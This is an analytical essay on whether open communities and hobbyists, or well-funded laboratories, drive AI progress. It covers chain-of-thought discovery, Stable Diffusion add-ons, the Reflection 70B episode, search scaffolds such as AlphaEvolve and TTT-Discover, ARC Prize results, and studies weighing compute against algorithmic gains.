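An early LessWrong post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes one of these experiments, in which the author tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The author used AI Dungeon to have GPT-3 propose a way of dividing the task, then used one copy to pick out the next number and another to keep a running total. This method worked, but GPT-3 struggled with larger sums, and the author had to correct mistakes and regenerate two answers. A reader who tried the opening prompt got a confused reply. Another warned that people could be doing much of the work themselves through their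 prompts in such demonstrations.

These posts are good evidence that users noticed the effect first, but they didn't establish how often it worked, on which problems or with which models. Google's chain-of-thought paper did that in January 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues gave models the same example problems with either worked solutions or only the answers, and compared their scores on standard tests. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, worked solutions raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from about 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or got worse, a pattern few hobbyists could have discovered systematically.

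Google's researchers could also draw on earlier academic and industrial work. In 2017 a DeepMind team had trained networks to write out their reasoning for algebra problems, and another Google team published a "scratchpad" method in late 2021. The players have a good claim to finding that GPT-3 could reason this way without extra training. But there is no clear evidence that Google took the idea from AI Dungeon, so their claim to having caused the later research is weak.

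Even so, the discovery did more than spread existing capability. GPT-3 was among the best language models of its time, and users got it to solve problems that its developers had reported it could not solve reliably. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the chain-of-thought paper appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and concludes that developers may be unable to measure all of a model's abilities before release. The players did not need weights or a training budget, only access and a reason to keep trying, both of which a closed model with many users can provide.

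### What the community added to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was a joint project of academics in Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI. It generates images from text, but it is hard to specify in words exactly where a person's arms should be. ControlNet, introduced by Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala at Stanford in February 2023, lets users add a sketch, a depth map or a stick figure to the text prompt.

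ControlNet freezes the original model and trains a copy of part of it to process the extra picture. The connections between the two start at zero, so at first the copy has no effect and can't damage the model's existing abilities. Training then gradually increases its influence. Hobbyists quickly built ControlNet into their tools, and Stability AI later released ControlNets for its own newer models. Academics invented ControlNet, however, and researchers at Tencent and Peking University published a similar method within days.

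The community had a larger role in the use of LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method that Microsoft had developed for language models. Simo Ryu, an independent developer, adapted it to Stable Diffusion in December 2022. Hobbyists then worked out how many pictures to use, how to caption them and which settings kept the model from merely memorising them. They shared thousands of small files that each add a particular character or visual style. Google's DreamBooth had already shown how to teach an image model a new subject from a few photographs, so hobbyists mainly made this ability cheaper and easier to share. What they learned about training settings was new practical knowledge, but it is hard to tell whether closed image generators use it because their developers disclose so little.

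### Reflection 70B, a claim that failed

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to notice and correct its own mistakes, using data from the company Glaive. If the published scores had been right, a tiny team's model would have matched or beaten some of the best closed models on several tests.

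Outsiders found problems within days. A researcher pointed out that the reported GSM8K score was above 99%, even though more than 1% of the test's official answers were probably wrong. Artificial Analysis tested the downloadable weights and found that they did worse on MMLU than the ordinary Llama 3.1. Users who compared the files reported that they looked like a modified version of the older Llama 3. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private version. This version did better, but users found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

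Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, denied using Claude but acknowledged in October that a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the scores. These checks were possible because the weights were public, so anyone could run the model and compare it with the one it was supposedly based on. Testing would have been much harder if the model had been available only through a private service.

Training a model to correct itself was a sound idea. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a week after Shumer's announcement, corrected itself far more successfully than Reflection did. Self-correction was easy to propose, but making it work required a training method that Reflection's developers didn't have.

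### The problem with a list of successes

People remember YaRN because large companies adopted it. Thousands of other proposals on Reddit and GitHub disappeared, and nobody has counted them. A list of famous inventions can show that open communities sometimes produce useful methods, but not how often they do or whether they are more productive than company researchers. The results look worse where outsiders have a complete sample. For example, most of the public fine-tuned models used in merging experiments were worse than their ancestors.

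Secrecy can bias the list in either direction. A company may have used a method for years before a hobbyist published it, which makes the hobbyist's work look more original than it was. Companies can also adopt public ideas without credit, so some contributions are missing from the list. Some discoveries were also nearly simultaneous. Without kaiokendev, Meta would still have published position interpolation within days, so the blog post's effect on progress was probably small. No rival is known to have been close to publishing YaRN's complete recipe, so YaRN is a better candidate for a contribution that changed what companies did.

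One way to reduce the bias is to trace every disclosed part of a finished model, so that techniques aren't chosen for their fame. The architecture section of OpenAI's gpt-oss document lists about nine borrowed or adapted techniques. YaRN came mainly from hobbyists, and a method for keeping the model's internal numbers at a stable size came from university researchers. The adjustment to attention may owe something to Miller. Most of the others, including RoPE, came from companies. This is only one model, and the techniques differ greatly in importance.

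## Search and agent programs built around existing models

Outsiders can get better results from a model without changing its weights or design, even if the model is closed, by writing a scaffold, a program that calls the model many times, checks its answers and keeps the best. In 2025 and 2026 several scaffolds beat the laboratories' own published results, though nearly all used a model trained by a large company.

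### How the loop works

The best-known scaffold of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. One of its test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The search runs as follows:

1. **Set up.** A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a separate program that scores any answer. For the circles, the evaluator checks that none overlap and adds up the radii.
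2. **Generate.** The model writes new versions of the program.
3. **Run.** The scaffold runs each version and the evaluator scores the result.
4. **Keep.** The scaffold stores the best versions, along with some weaker but different ones so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.
5. **Feed back.** It puts some of the stored programs into the next prompt, with their scores and any error messages.
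6. **Repeat** the last four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

Repeated attempts are useful because the evaluator can pick out the ones that succeed. A model that seldom solves a problem will often solve it at least once in hundreds of attempts. A graded score helps more than a pass or fail, because the model can build on an answer that is only slightly better than the last.

### ARC Prize: a lead of a few months

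The non-profit ARC Prize publishes ARC-AGI-2, a test of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a rule is applied, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The examples also work as an evaluator, since a scaffold can reject any rule that fails to reproduce them.

ARC Prize (2025) describes two scaffolds by individual researchers. Jeremy Berman's scaffold repeatedly revised a rule written in plain English, while Eric Pang's wrote rules in Python and built up a library of useful functions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook both scaffolds in November 2025, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

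A start-up called Poetiq built a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro. According to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*, the scaffold has the model generate, criticise, refine and verify an answer, without any further training. ARC Prize verified the result in December, and Poetiq published the code.

| System | Made by | ARC-AGI-2 score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
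| Gemini 3 Pro alone | Google | 31 | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Anthropic | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | Start-up | 54 | $31 |
| NVARC | Nvidia researchers | 24 | $0.20 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Company researcher | 8 | – |

Poetiq's scaffold scored 16 points higher than the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, but it cost 38 times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3 Pro alone. The lead was brief, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also passed 50% that month. IntuitionLabs reports later scores of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and, in March 2026, 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

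These later models had no outside scaffold but did much of the same work internally. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize had predicted that laboratories would build general versions of such loops into their products. Familiarity with the puzzles may also have helped. Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours when the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, which suggests that it had seen ARC data in training.

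Scaffolds still helped the newer models. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% on the public puzzles, and Imbue (2026) raised this to 95.1% at $8.71 per puzzle. Imbue's scaffold removed 59% of the model's remaining errors, compared with 33% for Poetiq's, although it gained only 7 points to Poetiq's 23. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize tested Poetiq on hidden puzzles, where models often do worse. In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a successor made of interactive games, and the best models initially scored below 1%.

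### Small models on a small budget

ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit for contest entries as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, which rules out Poetiq's approach. The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams. The winners, two NVIDIA researchers competing as NVARC, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher at about four times the cost, so NVARC's result was mainly an advance in efficiency, made by company staff.

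The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who worked at Samsung, won the contest's main paper prize. TRM has only 7 million weights and isn't built around an existing model, but it puts a similar loop inside the network. It starts with a rough answer and numerical working notes, updates the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer. It can repeat this process up to 16 times.

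TRM scored 45% on the older ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2, far behind the leading models. It also can't hold a conversation or write a program. But NVARC's winning entry included components based on TRM.

### Did the rebuilds of AlphaEvolve find anything new?

Google kept AlphaEvolve's code private. Asankhaya Sharma, co-founder of the start-up Patched.Codes, released an open version called OpenEvolve within days of the announcement. Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025) describes its progress on the circle problem. The starting program produced circles whose radii added up to 1.87, and the total rose to 2.18 by the tenth generation and 2.32 by the hundredth. The search stalled until the developer changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. The model then wrote a program that used a standard numerical optimiser and reached 2.634.

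The article presented OpenEvolve's result as matching AlphaEvolve's 2.635 to within 0.04%. But according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), 2.634 had been the best known value since 2012, and AlphaEvolve's whole contribution was to raise it to 2.63586. OpenEvolve had reproduced the method and roughly equalled the old record, but not AlphaEvolve's improvement on it.

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that had earlier automated model merging, went further. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, made three main changes to reduce the number of attempts:

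- The scaffold prefers to build on programs that score well and have few descendants.
- It compares each new program with the stored ones and rejects near-copies before running them.
- It gives more work to whichever language model has recently produced the largest improvements.

ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 after trying 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. The improvement of 0.00012 is tiny, but the evaluator's error tolerance of 0.0000001 doesn't explain it, because shrinking all 26 circles by that much would lower the score by only 0.0000026. An updated AlphaEvolve had reached the same value by around November 2025, so ShinkaEvolve held the record alone for about two months.

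ShinkaEvolve's elaborate design may have mattered less than the result suggests. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared it with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 on each. The first method used the model to generate many separate programs and kept the best. The second prompted the model with a random selection of its earlier working programs, and it equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and the published AlphaEvolve results on four.

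The people who set up the search influenced the results more than the search's design did. ShinkaEvolve found its circle-packing record in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider range of solutions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

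AlphaEvolve kept a big lead on one of the nine problems, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while the cheaper methods found at most 438. Outsiders matched Google's system on many problems but not on all of them, probably because Google used a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

### TTT-Discover: training during the search

AlphaEvolve and its open versions leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model learns only from what the scaffold puts in the next prompt. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained the model on its own attempts while it was still working on the problem. The team came mainly from Stanford, Nvidia and other universities and companies. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and repeats four steps 50 times:

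1. Choose eight promising earlier solutions, favouring those that have led to good results or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Have the model write 64 new attempts from each, making 512.
3. Run and score all of them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to update a small set of added weights (LoRA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average answer, whereas a discovery needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight that rises exponentially with its reward R:

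weight = exp(βR) / average of exp(βR) over the group

Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and β is 2. Their weights are 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60. Subtracting 1 from each weight gives the strength of each update: −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. Subtracting the average reward from each reward would instead give −1, 0 and +1. TTT-Discover therefore discourages the middle attempt and reinforces the best one more strongly. It adjusts β during the search because a fixed value worked less well.

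A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. The table also shows the same model's results from 25,600 separate attempts without training or feedback.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
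| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Chip program, microseconds on an H100 (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The first row concerns a question Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about splitting a set of whole numbers in two. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had. Anyone can check the new bound by evaluating the published function. The chip program performs a calculation that the protein-folding model AlphaFold uses. GPUMODE, an open community that runs contests for such programs, confirmed that this one was faster than every human entry. However, the organisers warned that the program's low-precision arithmetic could cause problems in full workloads.

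TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second inequality and did not beat the best human program in another chip contest. Its contest score in the last row was only 65 points above the best human's, and the search had started from another AI system's strong solution. On cleaning up noisy data from single cells, it scored 0.71, but OpenEvolve with the same model had already reached 0.70. Even so, no earlier person or published system had reached its mathematical bounds or the speed of its fastest chip program, so these are frontier advances, though narrow ones.

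Other researchers soon made the method work with less compute. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) ran a variant on a single workstation chip for about 32 hours and equalled the record for 26 circles with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In October, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) left gpt-oss-120b's weights unchanged and had the model keep a memory of what it had learned during the search. This lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380862 and the first autocorrelation bound to 1.502745. Another scaffold had thus beaten TTT-Discover's records on these two problems within about nine months at most, so training during the search may be less important than it first appeared.

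### How much of the gain belongs to the model?

Replacing the model while keeping the scaffold gives some idea of how much each contributes. With Qwen3-8B instead of gpt-oss-120b, TTT-Discover's Erdős bound was 0.380932, slightly worse than the human record, so the scaffold needed the stronger model to find anything new on that problem. gpt-oss-120b also produced part of the improvement over AlphaEvolve almost alone, since separate attempts by the model accounted for more than a third of it.

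The chip program gives the opposite impression. The team removed parts of the method and measured the fastest program that each version found:

| Version | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 5,352 |
| Training, but starting from scratch each time | 5,274 |
| Building on earlier solutions, without training | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

All four versions used the same model, so the improvement from a poor result to a record came from the scaffold and the training. But the credit can't be split into fixed shares between these and the model, because a scaffold can't select a good idea that the model never produces, and this model rarely produced its best ideas without feedback.

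Scaffolds can also transfer between models. Poetiq reported that its scaffold brought Claude Opus 4.5 to about the same score as Gemini 3 Pro, at roughly twice the cost. The Decoder reported that the scaffold later reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle. That score was on public puzzles, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54% that ARC Prize had verified on hidden ones.

Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a scaffold for AIME mathematics problems. The scaffold has the model write three solutions, review each one and combine them, which takes seven calls. They developed it with OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano and found that it also improved three stronger models. But when Gideoni and colleagues tested automatically designed scaffolds on new problems, all did worse than taking the most common of several answers. The search had scored each candidate using only three tests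 on a small set of problems, so it often selected scaffolds that had scored well by luck.

### AutoGPT and OpenClaw

Scaffolds can also carry out everyday tasks. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The user gave it a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break the goal into tasks, search the web and decide what to do next. AutoGPT became very popular but often got stuck repeating steps, because GPT-4 made frequent mistakes and most everyday goals had no evaluator to catch them.

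Richards turned the project into a company. The laboratories now sell similar agents, but OpenAI had already trained a model to browse the web in its 2021 WebGPT project. AutoGPT's clearest contribution was to show how many people wanted such a program and how unreliable one was with the best model of the time.

Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw had better models to work with. He built the first prototype in an hour by connecting Anthropic's Claude Code to WhatsApp, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI hires the developer behind OpenClaw*. Users could then send instructions from their phones to an agent on their own computer. The project's public code dates from 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks (Willison, 2026).

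OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation with OpenAI's continued support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become central to the company's products, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* (2026).

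In September OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and connect to more than 4,000 apps. They resemble OpenClaw, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's developer, but the resemblance is only weak evidence that OpenAI copied the design. An always-on assistant is a fairly obvious idea, and Meta already had a rival called Muse, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

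OpenClaw made existing models more useful without improving their abilities, so it is closer to diffusion than to a frontier advance. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote in a blog post that building an agent anyone could use would require "access to the very latest models and research", which he expected to find at OpenAI. By October he was claiming to have used $10 million worth of tokens there in a month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). That amount would pay for about 20,000 runs of TTT-Discover.

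## Compute, secrecy and shared findings: where efficiency gains come from

Muon and YaRN show that outsiders can invent methods that large developers adopt, but these examples don't show how much of AI's overall progress came from such methods and how much from more compute. Several researchers have tried to measure this across the field. They find that compute matters more than methods at the frontier, and that the methods with the largest effects help most when a developer has a lot of compute.

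### Two changes behind most of the gain

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments called ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million weights. In each ablation, they replaced one part of the model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

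| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer's main calculation, not after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of fixed-wave position encoding | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains don't simply multiply. From the separate results, the team expected the changes in design and schedule since 2017 to give a 3.55-fold gain together, but measured only a 1.33-fold gain. Another way of reading the training curves gives a 2.7-fold gain, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even with generous estimates for better data and other untested factors, the team could explain only a 76-fold gain at this small scale.

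The missing gains could come from scale-dependent innovations, methods whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. To look for them, the team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. An LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, squeezes everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier word. The researchers subtracted the part of the loss that no model could remove and fitted a curve to the rest, where C is training compute:

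- **Transformer:** remaining loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- **LSTM:** remaining loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster with scale, so its advantage keeps growing. A transformer built with pre-2018 parts had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, which suggests that the later design changes help about equally at every scale.

The other scale-dependent change was a rule for dividing extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into a bigger model. With 100 times more compute, their rule makes the model 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022, the Chinchilla work at Google's DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow about equally, by a factor of ten each. The two rules perform similarly in small training runs but differently in large ones.

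Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains at this budget multiply together, the table gives each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the scale-independent methods | 2.6 | 12% |
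| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Google's researchers introduced both dominant changes. An earlier version of the study extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where the two changes made up 91% of the gain, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, which conducted the study.

The main weakness is that the estimate extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude, because, as Epoch AI pointed out, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the same two algorithmic changes would still dominate. The experiments also leave out data and post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks that better data may account for most of the progress. If so, the study underestimates the importance of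 data work, which open groups do publish.

### How a small test can hide a large gain

Suppose a new method's loss exponent is 1.2 times the old method's, and the two perform equally at 10¹⁷ FLOP. If a developer trains with the new method and compute C, the old method needs this much more compute to match it:

compute-equivalent gain = (C / 10¹⁷)^0.2

The table also shows how long the run would take on H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed.

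| Compute | Chip time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3 seconds | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 7 hours | 2.5 |
| 10²² | 7,000 hours | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million hours | 40 |

The gains of 2.5 and 40 are calculated from the new method's budget. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget, which would give gains of 2.2 and 22.

A group that tested the method at 10¹⁵ FLOP would reject it, because it would seem to need 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. At 10¹⁸ FLOP it would show a 1.6-fold gain, but careful tuning of the old method can sometimes achieve as much. Only a developer with a large budget would see that the method was important. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that someone would have noticed. More compute therefore reduces the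 skill a researcher needs to recognise a good idea.

Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank as models grew, and Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped small runs but harmed large ones. Rich laboratories have made such mistakes too. Later researchers traced OpenAI's faulty scaling rule partly to the small size of the models used to derive it.

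The mixture-of-experts design may be another gain that small groups underestimate. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found it growing with scale. One put the gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The disagreement shows that even specialists find the size of the gain hard to measure.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a different explanation for why the largest gains depend on scale. Researchers may have developed methods for large runs because their budgets kept growing. If compute stayed scarce, they might instead find ways to get more from small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The historical record can't settle this because the field has never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

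### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested a version of the claim that small experiments can't reveal important methods. He listed 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

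The transformer was cheap to invent. Google's researchers trained all the models in their paper with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on machines with eight chips each. The last column below converts the totals to today's prices, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed.

| Method | Origin | FLOP | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Company | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $60 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $900 |
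| Chinchilla's rule (2022) | Company | 1.05 × 10²³ | $150,000 |
| DeepSeek's latent attention (2024) | Company | 1.56 × 10²³ | $220,000 |

The transformer's advantage depends strongly on scale, but it could be discovered with little compute because it was already large in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Small groups risk missing methods like the one in the worked example, which outperform alternatives only at a scale those groups can't reach.

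Barnett counts only published experiments. The totals leave out failed attempts and the later, larger runs that showed a method still worked at scale. For a quarter of the methods on the list, researchers could skip long training runs, mostly because the method performs the same mathematics more efficiently. But several of these methods, though they need little total compute, divide the work among hundreds of chips at once, and few universities have that many.

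The compute used to develop new methods is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, developing a typical method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $1.4 million at the same prices and require a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. A few such projects would be affordable for a well-funded non-profit but not for a volunteer.

Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 methods to industry and seven to academia. The seven include AdamW and FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention that gives the same result. He credits none to a hobbyist, partly because of how he compiled the list. He left out YaRN, which DeepSeek-V3 used to handle longer texts, and credited Meta with raising the base of the position encoding, although bloc97 had earlier posted a similar change on Reddit. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from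 DeepSeek. The true share from outside industry is probably somewhat higher than seven in 36, but nothing in the list suggests it is close to half.

### Compute and scores across 809 models

A different approach is to compare finished models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They fitted this equation:

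log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which accounts for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%. With everything else equal, ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect measures one company's advantage over others, its "secret sauce". Dividing either effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute as a power of ten. The period effect for the latest models was 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times more compute.

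At the frontier, compute explained about 80–90% of performance. The best model early in the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after an adjustment for guessing, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times more compute, by outside estimates. That increase alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress and OpenAI's methods together added 1.0, but GPT-4.5's inefficiency compared with OpenAI's other models cancelled that gain.

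Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation. Some developers of small models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and even within a single company, the most efficient models were about 41 times as efficient as the least. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, and 8,000-fold when smaller ones are included. Better methods therefore did more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to create new ones, which fits the view that open communities mainly spread capabilities.

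### What the regression can't identify

These results provide little evidence about who invented the methods. If every company adopted a published method, the benefit would appear in the equation as shared progress whether a university or Google had developed the method.

The equation can also attribute gains from better methods to compute. Nearly all the models were transformers, so the 0.79 describes the effect of extra compute in a transformer. With LSTMs, the figure would probably have been lower and GPT-4.5's extra compute would have improved its score less. Gains from the methods that let developers use tens of thousands of chips at once are also counted as gains from compute, because these methods raise a model's score by making a larger run possible. "Compute explains 80–90%" therefore means that the developers of the best models had used far more compute, not that compute would have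 produced those models without better methods.

Besides secret algorithms, a developer effect may include better data, skilled engineering and access to a stronger teacher model, according to Mertens and colleagues. The 50-fold fall, for example, ends with a 4-billion-weight model that Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling it. That figure appears to leave out the larger model's training.

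Much of the effect of open communities' work falls in the remainder, which accounts for 47% of the variation across all models. Most of the 809 models are modified versions of about 200 base models, and Mertens and colleagues assigned each one its base model's training compute. If a volunteer improved a Llama model by fine-tuning or merging, the remainder would include that improvement, along with the effects of training on test questions and luck.

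Missing compute data especially affects the frontier results. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their closed models, so the team used an outside website's estimates for 16 of them. The main pattern held when the team dropped these models. The team also excluded ten reasoning models because it had no data on the compute that such models use while answering. When they were included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale, though compute still mattered most. The data end in March 2025, when reinforcement learning was only beginning to take up a large part of developers' effort.

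### Can developers with less compute invent more?

Epoch AI used similar evidence to argue that "compute-poor" companies, with around a tenth of the leaders' compute, are unlikely to invent efficient methods faster than the leaders do. Rich laboratories can run more experiments and test ideas at the scale where they will be used. They also benefit more from scale-dependent methods and can pay more for talent. By its estimate, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

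The opposing argument is that scarcity forces researchers to be inventive. A company that can't afford a large training run has more reason to look for savings. It also risks less on an unusual design, because its failed runs cost less than OpenAI's.

DeepSeek is the best example. Its multi-head latent attention, introduced in May 2024, reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Ordinary attention stores a separate key and value for every earlier fragment of text in each of its parallel "heads". DeepSeek's version stores one compressed list of numbers per fragment, from which the model can recover what each head needs. DeepSeek-V3 keeps 576 numbers per fragment in each layer, where ordinary attention would keep 32,768. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, also saves memory. One would expect a company short of chips to invent such methods, and other developers adopted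 both.

These examples show that a company doesn't need the most compute to invent something important. They are weaker evidence that volunteers can do the same. The published experiments behind latent attention used about 3,900 times as much compute as those behind the transformer, so DeepSeek was short of compute only in comparison with OpenAI and Google.

Epoch AI's list of famous inventions shows where they came from, but not why. The transformer's $60 of compute suggests that Google's computers weren't the main reason it was invented there. Google also employed many of the best researchers, who might have had the same idea at a university. Epoch AI concedes that such inventions may not have needed much compute but thinks it significant that they came from rich companies anyway.

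### Where the research compute goes

Testing ideas takes far more compute than training the model developers release. Lambert estimates that research uses about 80% of total compute, based on two studies that measured this share in different ways.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Ai2's Olmo 3 took 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 6.85 million, or 82%, went on experiments, failed runs and tuning. The share was 68.5% in pretraining, where the final runs are very large, and over 91% in every stage of post-training. For an earlier generation of Ai2's models, which had fewer stages of training, the overall share was about half.

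*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Developer | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 82.2% |
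| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | 77.4% |

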